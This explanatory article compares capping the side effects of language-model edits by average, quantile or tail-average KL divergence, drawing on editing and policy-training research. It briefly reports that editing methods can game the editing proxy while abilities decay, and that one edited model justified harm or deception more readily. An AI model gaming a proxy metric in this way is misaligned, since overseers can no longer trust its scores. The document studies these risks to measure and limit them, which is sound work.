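# Capping the side effects of model edits by average, quantile or tail average

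## Model edits, their side effects and three ways to cap them

Model editing changes a trained AI model in one narrow respect without retraining it from scratch. Developers edit language models to correct a fact, remove unsafe knowledge or change how a model answers. An edit usually also shifts the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs, and this unwanted shift is called collateral damage. A developer can cap it by rejecting any edit whose damage on a set of test inputs exceeds a chosen limit. Because damage differs from one input to the next, the developer first has to choose which summary of it to cap. The options here are the average, a high quantile (for example, the level that 99% of inputs do not exceed) and the average over the worst few per cent of inputs.

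### What an edit changes

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. These stay fixed after training, so the facts in them go out of date. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) call retraining from scratch the cleanest remedy, but also the slowest and most expensive. Editing the model is cheaper. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the edited model should answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" when a user asks "Who is the president of Mexico?" It should give the same answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?", and its answers on unrelated matters should not change. Researchers call these three properties reliability, generality and locality.

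Many experiments use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022 that alters a single weight matrix inside the model. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of internal activity that the subject of the fact produces, and the value is what the matrix returns for that key. To make W return a new value v, ROME adds an update Δ to it, which Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, write as

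Δ = (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. For the edited subject, the output changes by exactly v − Wk, which brings it to v. For any other input, with key k′, the output changes by the same vector times the ratio (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. That ratio is seldom exactly zero. The model uses the same matrix for everything it reads, so inputs whose keys overlap with the edited key move along with it.

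Unlearning aims to remove knowledge instead of replacing it. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies editing methods to this task and warns that some of the knowledge may remain and unrelated abilities may get worse. Steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs, but not its weights. A common version, ActAdd, adds a vector that points towards the wanted trait. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Steering that succeeded 30–40% of the time reduced the model's performance on other tasks by 10–20%. A gentler method preserved that performance but steered successfully less than 10% of the time.

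### An edit and its side effects

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium, a small language model from OpenAI, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They chose a false fact because any trace of it must come from the edit rather than from training. The edit worked, but once a text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican".

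CounterFact, the standard test at the time, was poorly suited to catching this because its test prompts don't mention the edited subject. They cover closely related facts, such as Montesquieu's mother tongue after an edit to Danielle Darrieux's. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating the edit before each test prompt. In GPT-J, a larger open model, edited with ROME, this lowered the share of prompts on which the true answer remained more likely than the edit's false one from 79% to 33%. Part of that drop comes from the added sentence itself, since the share also fell in the unedited model, from 83% to 63%.

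Side effects can be harder to predict. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits to Meta's Llama3-8B. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Afterwards the model mentioned Albania, Belarus and the USSR more often on unrelated prompts, and often described entertainers as political figures. The paper also examines a Llama2-7B model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. That model left more blanks and made more factual errors when completing sentences about unrelated people and things, although the effect was mild.

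Some changes beyond the edited sentence are welcome. If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the athlete's nationality should not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort the facts around each edit into these two groups in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Only changes to facts that should have stayed fixed count as collateral damage, so a developer needs a list of those facts before measuring the damage.

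### Measuring the change on one prompt

A language model reads a text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. These probabilities together form the next-token distribution. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to token w after some prompt, and Q(w) the probability that the edited model gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original to the edited distribution is

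KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose the prompt is "Obama was born in" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Original P | Edited Q | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
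| Hawaii | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.555 |
| Chicago | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.110 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.445 |

The damage on this prompt is about 0.44 nats, measured from the original distribution to the edited one. Measured from edited to original, it is 0.71 nats. Original-to-edited is the usual choice in this literature and is used below unless otherwise stated. It weights each token by its original probability, so it mostly reflects the probability that the edit has taken away from answers that used to be likely.

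If an edit changes an even choice between two tokens to 60 to 40, the shift is 0.02 nats. If it lowers a token's probability from 100% to 61%, the shift is about 0.5 nats. At 4 nats, a token that had a probability of 100% now has less than 2%.

Many studies use a coarser score. *ROSE* (2026), which covers edits to models that handle both images and text, defines locality as the expected share of unrelated inputs on which the output stays the same. This score misses any shift that does not change the top answer. If Hawaii had kept a probability of 0.45 in the example and Rome had reached only 0.40, the top answer would still be Hawaii, so the score would show no damage even though the divergence would be 0.36 nats.

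### Damage to tokens, prompts and edits

Measuring damage on one prompt gives one number. The numbers from many cases form a damage distribution, and a cap is meaningful only once the developer defines a case. A case can be a token within a prompt, a prompt used to test one edit, or one of the edits that a method makes.

The model predicts a next token at every position in a prompt, and an edit may disturb one position badly and the rest hardly at all. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) documents this pattern for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a broader kind of training than an edit. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the distribution changed a lot, yet the distribution barely changed at the great majority of its occurrences. An average over positions can hide damage at a single position. For example, a 50-token text with 5 nats of damage at one position and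 none elsewhere averages 0.1 nats.

The score also depends on how positions are combined. For *KLOD*, an editing method that tries to preserve next-token distributions, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) average some results over all tokens and others first within each test case and then across cases. If a ten-token prompt has 0.1 nats at each position and a two-token prompt has 1 nat at each, the average over all twelve tokens is 0.25 nats, because ten of them come from the long prompt. The average of the two prompt scores is 0.55 nats.

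Damage is typically uneven across prompts as well. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with KLOD and measured the divergence over the prompt text of each test case. The median was 0.063 nats, the mean 0.099 and the 99th percentile 0.513, about eight times the median. The choice of prompts can change the measured damage more than the choice of summary does. Huang and colleagues tested only facts that were near the edited one and should have stayed the same. GPT-J's answers went from right to wrong on 64.74% of these facts, averaged over five editing methods. A test set of distant, unrelated questions could make the same edits look much safer.

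Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT2-XL and tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity hardly changed when they edited "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" to end in "Australia", but it rose fiftyfold when they edited "China is located on the continent of" to end in "Antarctica". The subject of the China edit is a single token at the very start of the prompt. In such cases the denominator in ROME's formula can be tiny, which makes the update to the weights enormous.

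Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, counted how often this happens. They used ROME to edit each of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact separately, starting from the original model each time, and treated a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. GPT-2-XL collapsed in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21, which is fewer than four in a thousand edits for each model. The worst GPT-J edit cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to zero. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed the problem because they tested only samples of edits or relied on average scores.

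A cap over prompts therefore protects the users of one edited model, but it doesn't limit the side effects of the method's next edit. A developer who runs an editing method unattended would also need a cap over edits.

### The mean, the quantile and the tail average

Most editing research uses averages. Locality is an average, and Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage in steering as an expected squared change. Ikram and colleagues write preservation as a constraint. They maximize the edit's success while keeping the average loss on a reference dataset within a small tolerance of its value before the edit. Other summaries of the same measurements are just as easy to compute.

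Let d₁, …, dₙ be the damage on n cases. The mean cap limits

M = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n

The quantile cap limits the smallest value that at least a share α of the cases do not exceed:

q(α) = min { x : at least αn of the cases have damage ≤ x }

The tail-average cap limits the average damage in the worst 1 − α of the cases. If (1 − α)n is a whole number m, this is

T(α) = (sum of the m largest values) / m

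and for a continuous distribution it is the average of q(u) over all levels u from α to 1. In finance the quantile goes by the name of value-at-risk and the tail average by expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk; bank regulators have moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall.

This example uses three invented edits, each tested on 1,000 prompts at α = 99%. The quantile is the 990th value in ascending order, and the tail average is the mean of the ten largest values.

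| Edit | Damage on the 1,000 prompts | Mean | 99% quantile | 99% tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 nats on every prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 4 nats on 5 prompts, 0 on the other 995 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 nats on 20 prompts, 0.01 on the other 980 | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three edits have almost identical means. Edit B has the best quantile because its five damaged prompts all lie beyond the 990th value, so they don't affect the quantile. But its tail average is the worst, at 2, because its ten largest values are five fours and five zeros. Edit C has a quantile of 0.5 because it damages 20 prompts, which is more than 1% of the total.

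If the developer sets each cap at 0.1 nats, all three edits pass the mean cap, A and B pass the quantile cap, and only A passes the tail-average cap. The comparison is a little unfair because the tail average is never smaller than the mean or the quantile, so the same threshold makes a stricter cap. A developer could loosen the tail-average cap, but no threshold on the tail average would admit B and exclude C, as the quantile cap at 0.1 does.

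Both the quantile and the tail average also depend on the level α. B's quantile is 0 at 99.5% and jumps to 4 at 99.6%. C's quantile falls from 0.5 to 0.01 if the developer lowers α to 98%. The tail averages change less abruptly. At 98%, B's is 1.0 and C's is still 0.5.

Which edit is worst still depends on which prompts are affected. If B's five prompts are about drug doses, B is probably the most dangerous of the three. If they are garbled trivia questions that nobody will ask, a developer may well prefer B to an edit that shifts every answer slightly.

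### Where the positions part

The case for each cap depends on four points. First, edits A, B and C were designed so that the mean, quantile and tail average rank them differently, which may not be true of real edits. If real damage distributions mostly have the same shape, the edit with the lowest mean will also tend to have the lowest quantile and tail average, and the choice of cap will matter little.

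It is also unclear whether capping the damage from each edit limits the total damage from many. Developers rarely stop at one edit, and small amounts of damage accumulate. When Jeong and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with KLOD, the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same was 44.9% after 500 edits, 34.1% after 1,000 and 29.5% after 3,000. A cap on each edit is more useful if it implies some limit on the total. Advocates of the tail average point to its coherence, a set of mathematical properties that includes a rule for adding risks together.

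A cap that works well for checking finished edits may work less well when an algorithm optimises against it. An algorithm that searches for the strongest edit within the cap can end up causing damage that the cap does not limit, such as in the worst 1% of prompts under a 99% quantile cap. Ikram and colleagues warn that successful editing methods can "quietly game the editing proxy" while general abilities decay.

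The remaining dispute is whether divergence tracks harm at all. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that it does in steering: on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their average damage score and the model's accuracy had a correlation stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. But their score measures movement in the activations, and a benchmark covers only some of the ways a model can do harm. Pope and colleagues found almost no shift on a standard yes-or-no test of the model that had drifted towards Albania, although its longer answers covered different subjects and sometimes justified harm or deception more readily.

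## The case for capping the average

A cap on the average limits the total damage over all test prompts. That total is the right thing to limit if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask and every harmful answer counts the same. Under those conditions, a low average guarantees that the edited model gives few additional harmful answers, whatever the developer counts as harmful. The average is also the easiest of the three summaries to estimate from a small test set and to build into an editing algorithm.

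### How the average became the usual measure

CounterFact's original scores include the share of prompts on which the correct answer remains more likely than the false one, and the average gap between the two probabilities. Both scores use only two tokens per prompt, so they miss a shift towards a third word, such as "Vatican" in the Louvre example. In 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary, and averaged it over the test prompts. They gave each average a 99% confidence interval, which shows how precisely they know the average but not how much the damage varies from prompt to prompt.

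The sentence added to the harder prompts lowers the unedited model's score too. KL divergence also solves this problem, because it compares the two models on the same prompt and so counts only the difference that the edit makes. On GPT-J, the average divergence after ROME edits was about five times as high on the harder prompts as on the standard ones. It was about eleven times as high for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, but only about 1.6 times as high for a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer and limits the change to each weight. Once the prompts were suitable, the average was enough to expose the side effects. MEMIT had the lowest average on the standard prompts, but the baseline had the lowest on the harder ones.

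CrispEdit turned the average from a score into a constraint. The version that Ikram and colleagues start from limits the change in average loss, so an improvement on one reference text can offset a deterioration on another. For large models they replace this change with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation around the original model's outputs. Let z₀ and z be the scores that the original and the edited model give to each token before converting them into probabilities P and Q. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the Bregman divergence on one prediction is

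ln Σ exp(z(w)) − ln Σ exp(z₀(w)) − Σ P(w) · (z(w) − z₀(w)) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

The right-hand side is the KL divergence from the original to the edited distribution. It is never negative, so a gain on one text can no longer offset damage on another. The constraint is a mean cap in the sense used here.

An average also makes optimisation easier. For a small change Δ to the weights, the mean divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀGΔ, where the matrix G is an average over the reference texts. Ikram and colleagues approximate G once, store it and reuse it for later edits. CrispEdit then removes from each update the directions in which the divergence would rise fastest. This enforces the cap only indirectly, since the algorithm doesn't check the damage against a limit after each step. With the stored statistics, 3,000 edits take six minutes on one graphics processor. A tail average has no such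 fixed matrix, because the worst texts under one edit may not be the worst under the next.

CrispEdit also preserved the model's abilities when Ikram and colleagues computed these statistics from only 100 samples of Wikipedia text. With 100 prompts, a 99% tail average is the single worst value, so it is a very noisy estimate. An average over a small sample can also be misleading. If an edit damages five prompts in 1,000, a random sample of 100 misses all five about 59% of the time, and the sample's average, quantile and tail average of the damage are then all zero.

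Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit keeps the loss of ability below 1% on average. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.3 | 67.9 | −1.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.7 | 50.5 | −0.2 |
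| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.0 | 55.0 | −3.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 73.5 | 76.0 | +2.5 |
| Average | 64.2 | 63.8 | −0.4 |

In the average, the gain in mathematics offsets most of the loss on science questions. That loss may be due to chance, since three points on a 200-question test is only six answers. But the table shows a weakness of averaging signed changes in benchmark scores. A mean cap on KL divergence doesn't have this weakness. The differences between editing methods were much larger. After the same edits, MEMIT scored zero on GSM8K and AlphaEdit scored 45.5.

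### What a mean cap guarantees about harm

For a prompt x, let Pₓ and Qₓ be the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to complete responses. Let H be any set of responses that the developer considers harmful. The total variation distance between Pₓ and Qₓ, written TV, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, so the probability of a harmful response can't change by more than that. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance in terms of the KL divergence:

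|Qₓ(H) − Pₓ(H)| ≤ TV(Pₓ, Qₓ) ≤ √( KL(Pₓ‖Qₓ) / 2 )

The next step is to average over prompts. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. If M is the mean whole-response divergence, this gives

average of |Qₓ(H) − Pₓ(H)| ≤ √( M / 2 )

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) combines the same two inequalities to limit how far a training step can change an agent's behaviour. For an edit with a mean divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.1, or at most 100 additional harmful responses per 1,000 prompts. The developer doesn't have to list the possible harms in advance, because the bound holds for every choice of H. It also holds for the average of any severity score between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality applies to the divergence in either direction because total variation is symmetric, as Jia, Wang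 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*.

The bound depends on the divergence of the whole response, which is usually much larger than that of one token. This divergence is the sum of the expected next-token divergences along responses that the original model writes. If a response has 200 tokens and each contributes 0.0005 nats, the total is 0.1 nats, and the bound allows the probability of harm to change by up to 22 percentage points. Even a small cap on the average damage per token can therefore give only a weak guarantee for the whole response.

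A tail measure can give the worse score to the edit with the lower limit on additional harmful responses. Because each prompt's limit depends on the square root of its divergence, the sum of the prompts' limits at a fixed mean is largest when the damage is spread evenly. If the figures for edits A and B are whole-response divergences, A's 0.02 nats on every prompt could produce up to 100 additional harmful responses per 1,000 prompts. B could produce at most five, because its damage is confined to five prompts, even though its tail average is 100 times as high as A's.

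A would come close to its limit only if the original model were evenly split between a harmful and a harmless response on every prompt, and the edit moved the split to 60 to 40. More often, a developer worries about harmful responses that the original model practically never gives. The bound is then stricter. If Pₓ(H) is zero, grouping all responses into harmful and harmless ones shows that

Qₓ(H) ≤ 1 − exp( −KL(Pₓ‖Qₓ) )

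For small divergences, the right-hand side almost equals the divergence. Edit A could then add about 20 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts instead of 100, while B could still add about five. This makes the mean cap's guarantee more useful, since a mean of 0.02 nats limits new harmful responses to about 2% of all responses. Spreading the divergence evenly still allows about four times as much harm as concentrating it, down from twenty times.

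These are limits on what an edit could do. A's actual shift might only replace words with synonyms, which would do no harm. The comparison also treats a wrong drug dose and a rude reply as equally harmful, so it is weaker if a few harms are far worse than the rest.

Pinsker's inequality can also be used to check published figures. In tests by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues on the harder prompts, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the false answer averaged 0.11 in the unedited GPT-J and −0.12 after ROME edits. A change of 0.23 requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.115, and therefore a mean divergence of at least 0.026 nats. The published mean divergence is 0.000018, so it can't be in nats as the paper defines the measure. The published values may still be comparable with one another if they share a scaling error, but not with divergences from other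 studies.

### What a mean cap guarantees about the tail

A mean cap also limits the tail. KL divergence is never negative, so the damage in the worst 1 − α of cases can't exceed the total damage. Dividing by the number of cases in the tail gives

T(α) ≤ M / (1 − α)

At α = 99%, the tail average is at most 100 times the mean. The quantile never exceeds the tail average, so the same limit applies to it. Edit B's tail average is exactly 100 times its mean, because all of its damage lies in the worst 1% of prompts, so no tighter limit can be guaranteed without further assumptions.

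A developer who wants the 99% tail average to stay below 0.05 nats can therefore cap the mean at 0.0005. This avoids having to estimate the tail, but it rejects many acceptable edits. For example, an edit might shift every prompt by 0.005 nats, perhaps by making "large" slightly more likely than "big". The cap would reject this edit because its mean is ten times the cap, even though its tail average is also 0.005, a tenth of the developer's limit.

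How strict the mean cap must be depends on how uneven real damage is. In the KLOD results, the 99th percentile was only about five times the mean. If a developer could rely on such a ratio for future edits, a much looser mean cap would keep the quantile low. The general guarantee must also cover edits like B, and it weakens as the tail gets narrower, so that at 99.9% the tail average can be 1,000 times the mean.

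The guarantee also fails for measures that can be negative. If a developer averages changes in loss or benchmark scores, large improvements on some prompts can offset serious damage on others, so capping the average does not limit the tail.

### Averages and maxima in policy training

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, offers a test of the mean cap because researchers have long debated whether to limit the average or the largest change in the model's policy. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each training step should increase the reward without changing the policy too much, and the permitted range of change is called a trust region.

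The limit is necessary because the training algorithm estimates the benefit of a step from data that the old policy produced. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the error of this estimate:

actual return ≥ estimated return − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · D²

Here D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ε is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected return. D is squared because the estimate already accounts for the first time the policies choose differently, so an error requires at least two disagreements. The proof uses the maximum because the new policy may often reach states that the old policy rarely visited, and an average over the old policy's states would give those states little weight.

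Schulman and colleagues could not cap the maximum KL divergence in practice, because that requires a separate constraint for every state. They capped the average instead and called this a "heuristic approximation". They could compare the two caps on only one task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart with a six-parameter policy. Learning was somewhat slower with the cap on the maximum, but the two caps otherwise had similar effects. This is weak support for capping the average, because a policy with so few parameters can hardly change a lot in rare states while changing little on average.

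Achiam and colleagues later gave the average a theoretical basis by using the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits to bound the difference in return between any two policies. The average divergence appears without the square, so the bound shrinks more slowly as the steps get smaller. The bound also still contains a maximum over states, which is the largest average gain or loss that the new policy's choices produce in any one state. It can be very loose. With a discount of 0.99 and an average KL divergence of 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400 times that maximum.

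Language models make the problem harder because they take thousands of steps per response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The two can give different probabilities even with identical weights. Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average divergence can bound the maximum. For example, if the divergence is 1 nat in a single context, which occurs with probability p, and zero everywhere else, the maximum is always 1 but the average is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

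This objection is serious if a developer must rule out large damage in every possible context, but the other two caps can't rule it out either. Once p is below 1%, the 99% quantile in this example is zero, and the 99% tail average is 100p, which approaches zero as p shrinks. Only a cap on the maximum would rule out such damage, and no finite test set can establish the maximum over all possible contexts.

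Li and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated benefit for a response of 4,096 tokens. They assume a reward between 0 and 1, a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token and a total of 0.01 nats over the response. The classical bound is 1,677. Their best new bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with additional information about total variation. Even 4.1 exceeds the largest possible reward, so the guarantee remains weak.

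Checking a finished edit is easier because the developer can compare the two models directly and doesn't need to know whether an estimate of the reward was accurate. With the same total of 0.01 nats per response, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to 0.071. The same limit applies to the average harm if the score measures harm instead of reward. The large error bounds in trust-region theory are therefore only a weak objection to a mean cap on finished edits.

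Even within policy training, the maximum isn't indispensable. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove two bounds for responses of up to T tokens. If the reward is never more than 1 in size, the error in the estimated benefit is at most

2T(T − 1) · D² and also at most 4S

where D is again the maximum total variation distance at any token, and S is the sum of the distances over a response, averaged over the responses that the old policy writes. In the example with a single rare context, S is at most p, so the error is at most 4p. The average misses the large divergence there, but it correctly shows that the effect on the expected reward is tiny.

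Which bound is tighter depends on the length of the response and the size of the change. If the distance is the same at each of 4,096 tokens, the maximum gives the tighter bound only when that distance is below about 0.0005. At 0.005, the maximum gives a bound of 839 and the average gives 82. The average has a larger advantage when the change is concentrated on a few tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which restates both bounds, likewise finds the maximum tighter for very small updates and the average more useful for long responses.

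Recent work still uses both the maximum and the average. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states its guarantee with the maximum over states. Jia and colleagues start from a maximum over prompts and replace it with the batch average "for tractability". *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the trust region as a cap on the expected sum over a response, which is a form of average, but its algorithm controls the probability shift of each sampled token separately. The average is common in practice partly because the maximum is hard to enforce.

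Li and colleagues tested caps on the maximum and the average while training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on mathematics problems. In separate runs, they discarded a response if its largest token divergence exceeded 0.05 nats or if its average exceeded 0.001. Either rule kept training stable. When they doubled the limits to 0.1 and 0.002, only using both kept training stable. Li and colleagues explain that the maximum catches outliers while the average limits the drift that accumulates over many tokens. A cap on the maximum also discards longer responses more often, even if the typical damage per token is the same, because they have more tokens that could exceed the limit. A cap on the average largely avoids this problem.

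## The case for capping a quantile

A quantile cap limits the damage on nearly all prompts. A developer might require that at least 99% of prompts shift by no more than 0.02 nats. Anyone can check this by counting the prompts above the limit. The check requires no assumptions about how large the worst values can get, and a few extreme values hardly affect the result. The cap's weakness is that it doesn't limit the damage on the remaining 1%. Its defenders reply that test sets measure this tail too poorly to base a limit on it.

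### What the cap guarantees about harm

A quantile cap on one measure of damage can be converted directly into a quantile cap on another. If 99% of prompts have a whole-response divergence of at most 0.02 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality the same prompts have a total variation distance of at most 0.1. On each of them, the probability of a harmful response can change by at most ten percentage points, however the developer defines harmful. A mean cap of 0.02 nats guarantees the ten-point limit only on average, so individual prompts can exceed it.

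The cap doesn't limit shifts on the other 1% of prompts. Edit B's 99% quantile would still be zero if its five damaged prompts shifted by 40 nats instead of 4. An algorithm that optimises against the cap could push damage into the uncapped 1%.

A quantile cap still limits the number of additional harmful responses, because no probability can rise by more than 1. Suppose the original model practically never gives harmful responses and the 99% quantile is 0.02 nats. Per 1,000 prompts, the edit could then add about 20 harmful responses below the quantile and at most ten beyond it, for a total of about 30, compared with about 20 under a mean cap of 0.02 nats. Leaving the prompts beyond the quantile uncapped is therefore a fairly small problem if all harmful responses count the same, but a much more serious one if those ten responses could be fatal medical advice.

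### How many prompts each cap requires

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from those that users will send, and none exceeds the limit. If more than 1% of all prompts exceeded it, the chance of this result would be below 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this is just under 5%, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of prompts stay within the limit. Reaching the same confidence for 99.9% of prompts requires 2,995 prompts with none over the limit, and for 99.99% it requires 29,956.

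With a larger sample, the developer can accept one prompt above the limit in a sample of 473, two in 628 or 83 in 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the 84th-largest value is therefore an upper confidence bound on the 99% quantile, while the best estimate is the 101st-largest.

Tests on small samples reject many acceptable edits. An edit that exceeds the limit on 0.5% of prompts satisfies the cap, but a sample of 299 prompts will include none over the limit only 22% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the edit would almost always pass.

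No comparable guarantee exists for the mean or the tail average of KL divergence, because the divergence has no upper limit. If an edit does damage V on one prompt in 10,000 and none on the rest, a sample of 299 prompts will contain only zeros 97% of the time. The true mean is V/10,000 and the 99% tail average is V/100, so both can be arbitrarily large, while the 99% quantile is zero. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, since the damaged prompts could be rarer still. To bound the mean or the tail average, the developer has to assume something about the values that the sample missed.

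A bounded measure removes this difficulty. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the developer knows the worst that an unseen prompt could contribute. If every tested prompt has a distance of at most t, these bounds hold with 95% confidence:

| Prompts tested | Share of all prompts above t | Mean | 99% tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | at most 1% | at most t + 0.01 | at most 1 |
| 2,995 | at most 0.1% | at most t + 0.001 | at most t + 0.1 |
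| 10,000 | at most 0.03% | at most t + 0.0003 | at most t + 0.03 |

With 299 prompts, the developer gets useful bounds on the quantile and the mean but learns nothing about the tail average, because every prompt in the worst 1% could have a distance of 1. Switching to total variation has little downside if the aim is to limit harm, since the guarantees about harmful responses already depend on it. However, total variation is harder to compute for whole responses, because it doesn't add up from token to token as KL divergence does.

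Even when no formal guarantee is needed, the tail average is harder to estimate than the quantile. With 10,000 prompts, a 99% tail average uses only 100 values. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the tail average's standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. If the share of prompts with damage above x falls exponentially beyond the quantile, this standard error is about 1.4 times the quantile's. If the share falls as 1/x³, the ratio is about three. If it falls as 1/x² or more slowly, the variance of the damage is infinite and the formula doesn't apply.

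### Methods that certify quantiles and tail averages

Counting exceedances works for one quantile chosen in advance. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) bound all quantiles at once. They sort the losses in a sample and calculate, for each one, a share of the population that very probably has no greater loss. This gives an upper bound on every quantile, and averaging these bounds over the relevant levels gives a bound on the mean or the tail average. The developer can choose the measure after seeing the results. But the bounds on the mean and the tail average are finite only if the loss has a finite upper limit.

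Snell and colleagues tested several such methods on a system that recognises objects in photographs, with 95% confidence. These are the tightest bounds they obtained, next to the actual losses on test data:

| Measure | Certified | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 | 15% |
| Quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 | 26% |
| Tail average | 0.419 | 0.207 | 102% |

A developer who capped the certified tail average would therefore have to reject systems whose actual tail average was only half the cap. The quantile is much easier to certify, but the mean is easier still, so for bounded losses this evidence favours the quantile over the tail average but not over the mean.

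Chen and colleagues applied the idea to toxic language. They took 10,000 prompts and generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. An automatic score filters the responses, and the method picks the loosest filter that keeps human-rated toxicity below a target with 95% confidence. In the experiment, an existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters. On prompts not used to set the filter, both the quantile and the tail average stayed close to or below their targets. Chen and colleagues prefer the tail average because they think quantiles "often underestimate the tail risk".

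A developer could use the same procedure to choose the strength of a steering vector, if damage rises with strength. But the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. The highest level in these experiments was also 90%, and a 99% level leaves a tenth as many values in the tail.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, found that the approximation fails in small samples. They used 200 cases to set a limit on the 80% tail average and checked it on 500 new ones. The method from Chen and colleagues kept the tail average of the new cases within the limit in about 84% of trials, short of the 90% target. The bounds from Snell and colleagues held in every trial but were far too strict. On photographs, with a limit of 0.4, they typically left the tail average more than 0.3 below the limit.

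The new method is valid for small samples and is less strict. The 200 known losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals. If old and new cases come from the same population, every way of distributing the 500 new losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method assumes that each new loss lies at the top of its interval, calculates the tail average for many random ways of distributing the losses, and takes a high quantile of the results. In tests on medical images, photographs and short texts, the limit held in 92% to 96% of trials, and on photographs the average gap fell to 0.08.

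This calculation also shows how little a sample reveals about the worst case. The chance that at least one of the 500 new losses exceeds all 200 known ones is 500/700, or 71%. Such a loss falls in the last interval, which ends at the largest possible loss, so Shi and colleagues need that maximum to be finite. Their method therefore can't certify the tail average of an unbounded KL divergence.

### Sensitivity to extreme values

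The quantile is also less sensitive to individual extreme values. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) illustrates this with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio at the French bank Société Générale. The 99% quantile is $8.887 million and the expected shortfall, or tail average, is $9.291 million. Adding a single loss of $20 million would raise the expected shortfall by about 12%. The quantile would only move up to the next-larger loss in the data, however large the added loss was.

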